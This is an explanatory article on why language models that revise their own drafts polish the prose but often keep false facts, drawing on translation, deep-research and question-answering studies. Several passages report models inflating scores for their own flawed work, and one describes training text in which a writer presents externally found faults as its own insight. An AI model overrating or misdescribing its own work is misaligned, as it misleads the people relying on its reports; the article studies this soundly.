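# Why language models that revise their own text tend to keep its factual errors

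## What happens when a language model revises its own draft?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by continuing text. People often ask a model to improve its first attempt through a self-revision loop, in which the same model drafts a text, criticises it and rewrites it, once or repeatedly. Researchers and companies use these loops to polish scientific prose, edit long reports and make training data for later models. The revised text usually reads better than the draft, but it is not necessarily more accurate. False statements, invented books and invented citations can remain after the rewriting.

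Long before computers, scholars faced a version of this problem in books copied by hand. Scribes corrected some of the mistakes in the text they were copying and passed on others. Textual critics, who reconstruct lost originals from faulty copies, had to work out which mistakes the scribes had corrected and which they had passed on.

### Where a model's knowledge sits

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The computation uses the model's weights, billions of numbers that its developers adjusted during training until the model predicted a huge body of text well. Everything the model can tell about the world is stored in those weights, but not as a file of facts it can look up. The model tends to get a fact right when thousands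 of training texts repeat it, but if only two or three mention it, the weights may barely record it. The model can still produce a plausible town or title in its place.

A model can also decline to answer, and models differ a lot in how often they do. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Their accuracy was similar, but oneAnswered 22% of the questions correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%, while the other answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. Unless the surrounding system lets a model search or open a document, it can use only its weights and the text in its context.

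### The loop, step by step

The standard form of the revision loop goes back to Self-Refine, a method that Aman Madaan and colleagues published in 2023. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the loop into an initial response, feedback on that response, and a refinement.

The model writes the draft from the user's request. To write the critique, the same model receives the request again, the draft, and an instruction to find faults and suggest repairs. It gets the draft back as plain text, so it normally has no record of why it chose, for example, one date over another. It then writes the revision from the request, the draft and the critique. Self-Refine also kept every earlier draft and critique in the input, so that a later round would be less likely to repeat an old mistake.

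The number of steps in the revision loop varies. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used two steps for logic problems and word games, with the model going straight from its old answer to a new one, and added a written critique for harder reasoning questions. Developers have also started to build the loop into the model itself. *R2-Write* (2026) creates training texts in which the writer's working notes quote a passage of the article and replace it with a better one. The faults identified in those notes come from a separate evaluation, but the writer is prompted to present them as its own insight.

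Whether a model corrects factual errors when it revises a draft depends largely on its instructions. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) includes a style-revision prompt with the instruction "Do not alter factual content." This sensibly protects the author's meaning, but a model that follows it has to leave a wrong birthplace unchanged even if it could have corrected the error.

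The revision loop also needs a stopping rule. The simplest is a fixed number of rounds. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), on a system that writes long research reports, compares one, two and three rounds of editing. Self-Refine could also stop early if the critique signalled that nothing needed changing. Another option is to stop when the text barely changes between rounds. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 conference abstracts ten times. After each round they measured the edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. They count an abstract as settled once two rounds in a row each score below 0.02 and change the word count by less than 3%. With the randomness in the model's word choice set to zero, the average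 edit distance was about 0.06 in the first round, and the model took 2.6 rounds on average to return an abstract unchanged. None of these rules checks whether the text is true, and the last two detect only whether the model still finds something to change.

### Revision with and without outside evidence

The basic loop adds no new information about the world. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this intrinsic self-correction, meaning revision that uses only the model and its own draft, with no search, tool, answer key or human feedback. The alternative, revision with external evidence, uses information the model did not produce, such as a retrieved page, a test result or a reference text.

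Revision that uses outside information is easy to mistake for revision that doesn't. Kamoi and colleagues point out that some well-known successes of self-correction used the correct answers, which ordinary users don't have, either to decide when to stop revising or to write the feedback. The enhanced editor in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* makes up to three passes over one draft, like a plain self-revision loop, but its input also includes up to 24,000 characters of excerpts from pages the system had already retrieved. It can therefore compare a sentence with its source, which an intrinsic loop can't do.

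Self-Refine in its basic form was intrinsic. Madaan and colleagues tested it on the models of the day, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and found large gains on tasks where a judge picked the better of two texts. With GPT-4, judges preferred the revised dialogue reply in 74.6% of comparisons and the first reply in 25.4%. On sentiment reversal, which means rewriting a review so that its opinion flips, the figures were 36.2% and 3.8%. On school mathematics, GPT-4 went from solving 92.9% of problems to 93.1%. GPT-4 had little room to improve, but GPT-3.5 had plenty and still solved 64.1% both before and after revision. The problem seems to have been the critique, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics problems was that everything looked good.

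These results come from models of 2022 and 2023, and some may overstate how much revision helped even those models. Kamoi and colleagues found that Self-Refine used poor prompts for some of its first drafts, including examples with wrong labels, but proper prompts for the revisions. Part of the gain may therefore come from first drafts that were worse than they had to be.

Tests on later models have had mixed results. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran one round of Self-Refine on puzzles and competition mathematics. Mean accuracy fell for GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 and rose slightly for GPT-4o. Stav and colleagues pooled five models and found that revision helped on every benchmark they tried. The most consistent gains came on a logic task in which the model can check a proposed answer against each condition in the question. Averages like these combine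 wrong answers that revision corrects with right answers that it makes wrong. Still, the logic task suggests that whether revision helps depends heavily on what a critic would need in order to notice the error.

### An invented biography with four faults

The following example is invented, and so is the person in it. Suppose that Ilse Marwede was a botanist from Linz, well enough known that a model asked only for her birthplace would answer "Linz". Asked for a short biography, without access to search, the model writes:

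> Ilse Marwede was a botanist born in Graz, and it was mosses that were the thing she mainly studied. She held the chair of botany in Prague from 1912 until her death in 1931, and retired from it in 1934. Her best-known book, *A Moss Flora of the Eastern Alps* (1908), went through four editions.

Neither she nor anyone else wrote such a book. The draft has four faults, which take different kinds of checking to catch.

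| Fault | What it takes to catch it |
|---|---|
| The clumsy clause about mosses | The text alone |
| Death in 1931, retirement in 1934 | The text alone |
| Birth in Graz instead of Linz | The model's memory |
| The book that never existed | External evidence |

Any competent reader can tell that the clause about mosses is clumsy without knowing anything about botanists. The reader can also see that the dates conflict, because the botanist dies in 1931 and retires in 1934, but can't tell from the text alone which date to change. If she did die in 1931, deleting the retirement fixes the sentence. Deleting the death instead would make the sentence just as consistent, but it would then falsely say that she held the chair from 1912 until she retired in 1934.

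Graz is the wrong birthplace, but it is a real city in the right country, and the sentence reads equally well with either name. The correct answer is available in the model's weights, but the model has to check where she was born, and a request to "improve this biography" may never prompt it to do so. Some methods therefore have the model ask itself separate questions about its draft. Huang (2026) notes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that such checks are limited because they still draw on the same knowledge as the draft. If the training texts barely mentioned the botanist, the model would have no birthplace to recall and would need external evidence to correct the mistake.

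The invented book is the hardest case. Like the wrong birthplace, it is a factual error, a false statement about the world, but it is also a fabrication, because no such book exists. The title is plausible for a moss specialist. The model cannot determine from memory whether the book exists, because its weights hold no complete list of books and it may fail to recall many obscure ones that do exist. At most, it can treat the title as doubtful. A search of library catalogues would come much closer to an answer.

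Such errors are common enough to matter. In a news article reposted by Human Progress as *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, a researcher named Asai reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access, about half as many as its predecessor, GPT-4o. The figure comes from one researcher, through the press, and includes muddled citations as well as invented ones.

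Now suppose the loop runs once and returns this:

> Ilse Marwede, born in Graz, was a botanist who specialised in mosses. She held the chair of botany in Prague from 1912 until her death in 1931. Her best-known book, *A Moss Flora of the Eastern Alps* (1908), went through four editions.

The revision fixed every problem that could be found from the text alone, but the errors about the birthplace and the book remain, now surrounded by better prose. This example is invented, so it does not show how often this happens. To measure that, researchers have to score the prose and the facts separately.

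### Scoring style and facts separately

To score style, researchers usually ask people or a second language model to choose between two versions or to rate each on a scale. Wu and colleagues had Google's Gemini rate a sample of their abstracts from 1 to 5 for clarity, conciseness and scientific style. They also had it rate technical fidelity, which is easy to mistake for truth. They told the reviser to keep every claim and number, and Gemini compared the versions with one another, so a revision that preserves a false number can score very well. The second Marwede biography would score well on Graz and on the book because it keeps what the first draft said about them.

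Huang draws the same distinction using a passage that names the previous holder of an office. A model that copies that name is faithful to the passage but wrong about the present, while one that gives the current holder's name is correct but unsupported by the passage.

Scoring facts means going through a text statement by statement. Claim-level factuality is the share of a text's separate claims that hold up when each is checked against a source. The usual procedure comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They took 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a biography of each. Human annotators, starting from a model's attempt, split each biography into short statements that carry one piece of information apiece. Other annotators then looked for each statement in the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score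 of a text is

> supported claims ÷ all claims in the text

and the score of a model is the average over all the texts it wrote, leaving out the requests it declined. Whole sentences would be too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and a language model judges each claim against them. Its estimate of a model's overall score came within 2 percentage points of the human one.

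In that study, Wikipedia supported 58.3% of ChatGPT's claims and 71.5% of those made by PerplexityAI, which could search the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became rarer in the training texts and it could recall less about them. Newer models do far better. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, gpt-5-thinking got 3.7% of its claims wrong on the FActScore prompts without search. With search, it got 1.0% wrong, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. OpenAI counts wrong claims, while Min and colleagues count claims that Wikipedia supports, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large for that difference to explain.

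The Marwede draft makes about eleven claims, such as that she was a botanist, was born in Graz and mainly studied mosses. Five of them are true, which gives a score of 45%. Four of the false claims are about her book's title, date, fame and editions. The revision drops the false claim about her retirement, leaving five true claims out of ten, or 50%. The score rises even though the revision adds no true claims. If the revision had also cut the sentence about the book, the score would have been five out of six, or 83%.

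Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures only precision, the share of a text's claims that are right, and not how much the text leaves out. They also give every claim the same weight and assume that the source does not contradict itself. A claim can be marked "not supported" simply because Wikipedia does not mention the matter.

Counting correct claims as well as errors helps reveal omissions. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* does this for answers to real users. gpt-5-main got 9.6% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, but made fewer correct claims per answer (5.9 compared with 6.8). A revision loop that deletes doubtful sentences could likewise lower the error rate while leaving the reader with fewer correct claims.

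## Does revision improve the style and leave false facts in place?

Several groups of researchers have scored texts for style and accuracy before and after a model revised them. Style usually improves, but accuracy often hardly changes, and it sometimes rises a little or falls. Most of the evidence comes from translation, where accuracy means agreement with the original sentence, and from research reports, where it means agreement with the cited web pages. Agreement with a source doesn't guarantee truth, but researchers can check it in each version.

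### Ten rounds of revised translations

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, tested six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini. Each model translated 100 sentences into English from each of four languages: Yoruba, Igbo, Javanese and Armenian. A more widely used language would have left little to correct, since GPT-4 already translated Chinese into English almost as well as people do. After translating a sentence, the model listed the errors in its translation and rewrote it, repeating this for up to ten rounds.

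The list of errors also determined each translation's score. A translation started at 0 and lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major error, down to a minimum of −25. The procedure kept a new version only if the model scored it higher than the previous one.

Xu and colleagues checked whether the translations had improved using BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a reference translation and predicts how people would rate it. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own work better and better scores, but the BLEURT scores did not rise. The Yoruba translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to another scoring program, UniEval.

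The gap between a model's score for its own work and the true score is its self-bias. For n texts, it is the average

> self-bias = (1/n) × Σ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)

where ŝᵢ is the score that the model is expected to give its own text i, and sᵢ is the text's true quality. If a model gives its translation −2 and the translation deserves −12, the self-bias on that sentence is 10. A negative value would mean that the model underrates itself.

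BLEURT only approximates human judgement, so a graduate student also marked 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before revision and after ten rounds:

| Model | Human score, before → after | Model's own score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 |

GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6, almost entirely because it scored its own output higher. Only one annotator scored the 50 sentences, so the small changes in the human scores mean very little. The growth in self-bias is harder to dismiss, because an unusually strict annotator would have been strict both before and after revision. But the procedure explains some of that growth. A new version was kept only if the model scored it higher, which favored versions the model happened to overrate over those it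 happened to underrate.

Revision did improve substance on another of their tasks, writing a text that contained about 30 given words. At first only about 2% of GPT-3.5's texts contained all of them. By the fifth round about 20% did, and then progress stopped. A model can catch a missing word without outside knowledge, by comparing its text with the list in the prompt. Even on this task, the models' estimates of their progress were well above the real gains.

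Xu and colleagues suspected that models favour text written in their own style. To test this, they had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase another system's translations of 100 Yoruba sentences without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. After the paraphrase, all three models' scores were more generous relative to BLEURT, mainly because the paraphrases were worse translations but the models scored them as better. A model that judges this way can mistake a change of wording for a correction.

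Larger size helped somewhat. In the Llama 2 family, self-bias kept growing in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models but levelled off after the fifth round in the 70-billion-parameter model.

### A mistranslation that survived two rewordings

One of the Yoruba sentences quotes someone describing 4-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 turned the age of the mice into their number, the mice into rats and the recovery into the onset of the disease. It then revised its translation twice:

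| Version | Translation | Human score | GPT-4's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | "At this point, we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | "Currently, we have four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 |
| Second revision | "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 |

When GPT-4 revised its translation from Yoruba, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but kept the mistaken reference to four rats. It had given its first draft the same low score as a human rater did, so it had detected serious errors, though not necessarily the right ones. After two rewordings, it gave the sentence a perfect score. Even a reader who knew no Yoruba could have objected to the English, since non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes are close to a contradiction.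 Errors that are visible in the text alone are easier to catch, but a model can still miss them.

Xu and colleagues also revised the same draft with help from InstructScore, a program that compares a translation with the reference translation. It gives the location, type and severity of each error, but not the right wording. After one round GPT-4 wrote "At this point, we have four mice without diabetes that were diabetic", which the human scored at −2. After another it wrote "We now have 4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic", which scored −1.

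GPT-4 never saw the reference translation, so it could apparently read the age of the mice in the Yoruba all along but needed feedback showing which part it had got wrong. The researchers picked this example, but the BLEURT scores of all three models also rose over five rounds of such feedback. However, the feedback was based on a reference translation, and people who already have one rarely need a machine to translate the sentence. Other kinds of outside feedback don't require a reference translation.

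### Literary translation by newer models

GPT-4 was poor at Yoruba, so its failure to correct itself might say little about models working in languages they handle well. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, tested newer models on long passages of fiction. The passages went from English into Czech, German, Spanish, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and from Japanese into Chinese. Professional translators marked the errors in more than a million words of output from four models. They scored accuracy, which covers wrong or missing meaning, separately from fluency and from style and terminology. When the instruction was simply to produce a better translation, the scores changed as follows, on a scale that runs to 100:

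| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

Revision improved fluency and style for all four models. It improved accuracy only for GPT-OSS-120B, which had the most room to improve because its drafts scored 58.8 for accuracy, while the other three models' drafts scored between 72.9 and 77.5. Accuracy fell for those three, although the smallest fall could be due to chance. The translators' overall ratings rose for all four models, so revision is still worthwhile for someone who wants a readable novel.

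A second test was more favourable to revision. Professional translators compared DeepSeek-V3's drafts with its fourth revisions, in passages of 200 to 300 words shown in random order. For fluency, they preferred the revision in 76.5% of comparisons and the draft in 2.0%. For accuracy, they preferred the revision in 50.0% and the draft in 15.7%, and called the rest ties. This is hard to reconcile with the slight fall in DeepSeek-V3's accuracy when translators marked individual errors. The comparison covered only two languages, and the results differed a lot between them. Excluding ties, the revision won 37 of 40 accuracy comparisons in Spanish but only 14 of 27 in German. Smoother passages may also have simply seemed more accurate to the translators.

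The effect of revision also depended on the instruction. Tan and colleagues compared several ways of asking DeepSeek-V3 to revise translations, using another language model as the judge. The general request lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and raised fluency by 2.6. A request to concentrate on accuracy raised accuracy by 1.0 point. When DeepSeek-V3 had to improve the translation without seeing the original text, fluency rose by 2.0 points but accuracy fell by 3.8, despite an instruction not to change the meaning.

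The version without the original is the closest to revising the Marwede biography from memory. DeepSeek-V3 could make the prose smoother without a source, but it had no way to detect when a smoother phrase changed the meaning.

A strict instruction can keep a model from changing the claims in a text as it revises, at least when the text is short. Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to revise abstracts without changing any claim or number, and Gemini rated ten of them. Average clarity rose from 4.0 to 5.0 and scientific style from 3.5 to 5.0. Technical fidelity, which doesn't measure whether the claims are true, stayed at 5.0 throughout.

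### What the reviser changes

Human editors of machine translations usually look for the faulty passages and change as little as possible. To test whether DeepSeek-V3 revises the same way, Tan and colleagues examined the probabilities it had assigned to the words in its draft. A low probability suggests uncertainty about a word. If revision targeted uncertain words, the changed words should have had lower probabilities than the others.

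DeepSeek-V3's edits showed no sign of concentrating on the places where the model was least certain. It changed about 21% of some 43,600 words. The chance that a randomly chosen changed word had a lower probability than a randomly chosen unchanged one was 0.503, about the same as a coin toss. The test has a weakness, since a word can have a low probability merely because several synonyms would have done equally well.

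Tan and colleagues also compared the average log probability per token that DeepSeek-V3 assigned to the whole draft and to the whole revision. After four rounds of sentence-by-sentence revision, the average rose by 0.057 when the model wasn't given the source text, so the result had become more typical of the language. When the model was given the source text, the average fell by 0.175, so the result had become a less likely translation of it. They conclude that revision moves a text towards the reviser's preferred way of writing more than it finds and repairs errors.

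The fall is weaker evidence than the rise because DeepSeek-V3 wrote the draft by picking the most probable token at each step, given the original. Almost any later change was therefore likely to lower that score.

Sometimes errors survive because the model edits so little. When Tan and colleagues asked models to revise one sentence at a time, the models typically replaced 25% to 40% of the draft. When asked to revise a whole passage of around 2,000 words, most models changed less than 5%, and GPT-4o changed about 1%. Someone who pastes in a long report and asks for improvements may get most of it back unchanged.

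The result also depends on which model revises. In one round, DeepSeek-V3 raised the overall score of translations by Qwen2.5-14B, a much weaker model, by 18 points. When Qwen2.5-14B revised DeepSeek-V3's translations, it lowered their score by about 10 points. A reviser seems to bring a text closer to its own standard, higher or lower. In self-revision, the same model writes and revises, so there is less to gain.

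### Research reports that lose their sources

A deep research agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Unlike a translator, who starts with the original text, it has to find its own sources. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five such agents 266 research questions. After an agent delivered its report, they sent one more message: "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." The message contained no hint about what was wrong, but this isn't intrinsic self-correction, because the agents had gathered outside sources.

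A language model then scored each report. For presentation it answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the structure was logical and the headings consistent. For coverage it checked how much of an expert's list of required points the report contained. To score the facts, it split the report into separate claims and compared each with the web pages cited for it. Two measures came out of this:

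> citation faithfulness = supported claims ÷ claims that have a citation
>
> claim groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims

The questions came from three collections, and the table gives the range of changes across them, in percentage points.

| Agent | Presentation | Coverage | Citation faithfulness | Claim groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | +0.7 to +2.9 | −3.9 to −0.8 | −10.3 to −2.4 | −8.4 to −4.4 |
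| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | +2.5 to +6.0 | −7.3 to −5.2 | −67.4 to −55.6 | −59.1 to −48.1 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | −0.2 to 0.0 | +3.2 to +3.8 | −8.5 to −3.3 | −10.4 to −1.0 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | −1.2 to +0.2 | −0.7 to +0.2 | writes no citations | writes no citations |
| DR Tulu | −1.9 to −1.1 | −0.7 to −0.1 | −5.7 to −2.6 | −3.5 to +0.3 |

Only the OpenAI and Perplexity agents show both better presentation and worse support. The other agents' first reports already scored above 96% on presentation, so they had little room to improve. Citation faithfulness fell for all four agents that cite sources. LangChain's agent covered more of the required points after reflecting, and the losses in coverage are statistically clear only for OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents.

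Revision can remove the support for a claim without making the claim false. Perplexity's average first report made about 153 claims, of which 126 had citations and the judge found 96 supported. After reflection, the average report made about 123 claims, but only about 25 had citations and the judge found 9 supported. In 68% of cases, the revised report had no citations at all. Most of the remaining claims could be just as true as before, but without citations, neither readers nor whoever revises the text next can check them.

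The scores of LangChain's agent fell for a different reason. Its average report grew from 62 claims to about 73, but the number of supported claims rose only from about 27 to 29. The extra unsupported claims might be true but unsourced, or they might be invented. The judge sorted claims into supported, contradicted and insufficiently evidenced, but both scores combine the last two. A count of contradicted claims alone would come much closer to measuring falsehood.

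The judge read a small model's summaries of the cited pages, and a summary could leave out the sentence that supports a claim. Such omissions would lower the scores both before and after revision, so they are unlikely to explain the drop.

Chen and colleagues continued to a fourth version of each report on a subset of 75 questions, and repeated reflection lowered coverage, citation faithfulness and claim groundedness. When a simulated user instead asked for one missing point, the agents supplied it more than 90% of the time, but on average they lost or weakened 31% of the required points that their reports had already covered. After reflection alone, that figure ranged from 8.5% to 20.5%, depending on the agent. Changes made in one round could also disappear in a later one. By the fourth version, Perplexity's agent had kept only 66% of the additions that the user had requested.

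Handing the revision to a separate model with web search fixed part of the problem. For OpenAI's agent, coverage after a specific request then rose by 5.1 points, instead of falling by 3.7. But citation faithfulness fell by 30.4 points, compared with 22.2 without the separate model.

These agents run on models from 2025, and newer models may revise more carefully. The only check on a stronger model used o3-deep-research, also from 2025, on ten questions. Reflection left its presentation unchanged and its coverage about the same, but citation faithfulness fell by 21.7 points. Ten questions are too few for a firm estimate, but nothing in the results suggests that a stronger model solves the problem.

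### When a readable answer passes for a corrected one

Some reported gains in accuracy come from better presentation. On tests with short answers, a program usually searches the model's text for a final answer and marks the question wrong if it can't find one. A model may work out the right answer but run out of space before stating it. If it states the answer on the second attempt, its accuracy goes up although it hasn't corrected anything.

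Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how often this happens. They asked models with between 0.8 and 12 billion weights to review their answers, and split the change in accuracy into three parts:

> total change = change in content + right answers that became readable − right answers that became unreadable

The change in content is measured only on questions where the program could read the answer both before and after revision. Qwen3.5-9B appeared to gain 14.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its change in content was 0.8 points. The 4-billion-parameter version appeared to gain 10.5 points, and its change in content was zero.

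An answer could become readable and change at the same time, so Chen, Qu and Wang took the reasoning the models had already written and forced each model to end it with an answer in the right format. In the eight combinations of model and test where unreadable answers were common, this removed a median of 71% of the difference between the total change and the change in content. Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. The rest may be real improvement, or the forced ending may have prompted a slightly better answer.

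Cut-off answers can also make revision look harmful. Qwen3.5-2B seemed to lose 21.3 points on school mathematics after revision when the prompts often left its revised answer cut off. With better prompts and more space, it lost 1.7 points. Older findings that self-correction helps or hurts may partly reflect the same problem, unless the researchers checked how many answers their program failed to read.

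With the formatting effects removed, most of the models with 4 billion weights or more hardly ever changed an answer. The main exception was on TriviaQA, which asks for short facts such as names and places. The 4-billion and 9-billion Qwen models changed 11% to 19% of their answers on that test and made a real gain of 1 to 5 points. Its questions are much like asking where Ilse Marwede was born, so revision can sometimes correct that kind of error. The two smallest models also changed their answers fairly often, but their scores fell on five of the six tests.

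Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed no change in content, despite apparent gains of up to 27.5 points. Most of those runs had too many unreadable answers to pass the study's quality check, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models.

Long texts have no single final answer to extract, but a similar problem could arise when a program scores their factuality claim by claim. Clearer sentences are easier to split into claims and match with a source, so a revision might raise the score by improving only the style.

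### What happens to individual false claims

Averages combine corrections with new errors, so they can't show whether false claims stay in place. The most direct test would be to mark every false claim in a set of drafts, have the model that wrote the drafts revise them without outside help, and record what happened to each claim. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for long texts.

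The closest work on individual claims is *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), which follows claims through a correction loop that uses external evidence, with a separate verifier and a collection of medical guidelines. In an audit of 160 claims, 59 were real errors by the model. The loop corrected 38 of these (64%), narrowed another 8 and left 7 uncorrected. Of the remaining 6, 4 ended in new harm and 2 had mixed outcomes.

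Even though the verifier had a source to check against, revision created errors as well as removing them. In 15 cases, the verifier rejected a correct claim and the loop rewrote it into an error. When the guidelines didn't cover a defensible claim, the loop sometimes weakened it repeatedly until the verifier stopped rejecting it. The final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier had rejected, 27 of which had been correct to begin with.

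Models can also keep repeating a false claim while endorsing it less often. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) followed twelve false claims through five rounds of short articles by four models. In each round, the models received six items that repeated the false version and two that gave the correct one. In some runs they also received the previous round's articles, and in others they received more outside material instead. By the last round, reusing the models' own articles had raised the share of articles that contained the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points, but lowered the share that endorsed it by 8.33 points.

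The writers kept receiving the false claims from outside, so this was not a self-revision loop. When Liu removed the false details from the reused articles, the errors mostly came back, probably because the outside material still contained them. The experiment does show that a study of revision has to record how certain a false claim sounds as well as whether it is present, since a model that changes "was born in Graz" to "was reportedly born in Graz" has weakened the error without correcting it.

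When models revise a text, they correct some factual errors but also make some true statements false, so it is too strong to say that revision leaves false facts untouched. The evidence better supports the claim that a general request to improve a text improves its prose far more reliably than its accuracy. Readers therefore can't take better prose as a sign that anyone has checked the facts.

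## How often does a second pass repair a wrong answer, and how often does it spoil a right one?

Repairs and new errors are easier to count on questions with one correct answer, because a program can mark the answer before and after revision. The repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the number of answers repaired and the number spoiled.

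### Early gains that came from the answer key

By 2023 several groups had reported that models could correct their own reasoning. Huang and colleagues repeated some of those experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They first followed the original procedure, in which a program checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the revisions once it was correct. Then they removed the key, so the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with up to two rounds of revision.

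| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with the key | Revised, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, facts from several articles | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, facts from several articles | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

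When the answer key decides which answers get revised, the model never revises a right one, so the harm rate is zero by design and revision can't lower the score. The first version of the paper by Huang and colleagues tested how much skill it takes to raise the score this way. On five-option questions about everyday knowledge, they replaced the model's corrections with random guesses among the options the key had not yet ruled out. Two rounds of guessing raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, nearly as high as its own corrections did. For GPT-4, guessing reached 91.0%, compared with 85.5% for its own corrections.

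The prompt probably contributed to GPT-3.5's large drop in accuracy on everyday knowledge, because telling the model to find problems with its answer implied that there were some. Huang and colleagues also tried three prompts with more neutral wording on GPT-4-Turbo. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell by between 0.5 and 3.5 points in the first round, and none of the prompts raised its accuracy on either test.

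Some reported gains from revision depended on an unclear prompt for the first draft. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, GPT-3.5's first drafts covered 81.8% of the words, more than the revised texts in the original study. Revising these drafts lowered the figure to 75.1%.

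Kamoi and colleagues turned such objections into two conditions for a fair test of self-correction. The model must not have access to the answer key, and its first answer must be the best it could have given with the same information. In their 2024 survey, they found no major study that met both conditions and showed success on general tasks by prompting alone. They made an exception for tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. For instance, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name separately. The lack of good evidence in 2024 doesn't mean that self-correction was impossible.

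### Right answers that change under questioning

Simple factual questions leave little room for a model to find a mistake in its reasoning. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models 3,270 yes/no questions from the BoolQ collection. All seven became less accurate when each answer was followed by the prompt "Are you sure? Think and answer again."

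The repair rates follow from the published accuracies and harm rates, because changing a wrong answer to a yes/no question makes it right.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Harm rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 83.6% → 78.7% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% → 79.2% | 11% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.6% → 62.5% | 34% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% → 49.2% | 59% | 68% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% → 52.8% | 27% | 20% |

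Llama 3.1 8B changed 59% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it was only slightly more likely to change an answer that was wrong. GPT-4o was more than twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but its accuracy still fell because it started with about five times as many right answers as wrong ones.

The question "Are you sure?" may work as a hint that the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly Llama 3 8B favoured the correct answer at each stage of its computation. The pattern after "Are you sure?" was very close to the one after "You are wrong."

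The length of the reply also affects whether the same internal signal precedes good and bad changes of mind. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to separate the wrong answers a model would keep from those it would correct, and then applied it to right answers. When replies were cut off at 96 tokens, the probe could partly predict which right answers the model would abandon, scoring 0.57 to 0.69 across three small models on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With 1,024 tokens, its score for Qwen3-4B was below chance, between 0.41 and 0.49. A model with no space to reason may simply be more or less inclined to switch, whether or not its answer is right.

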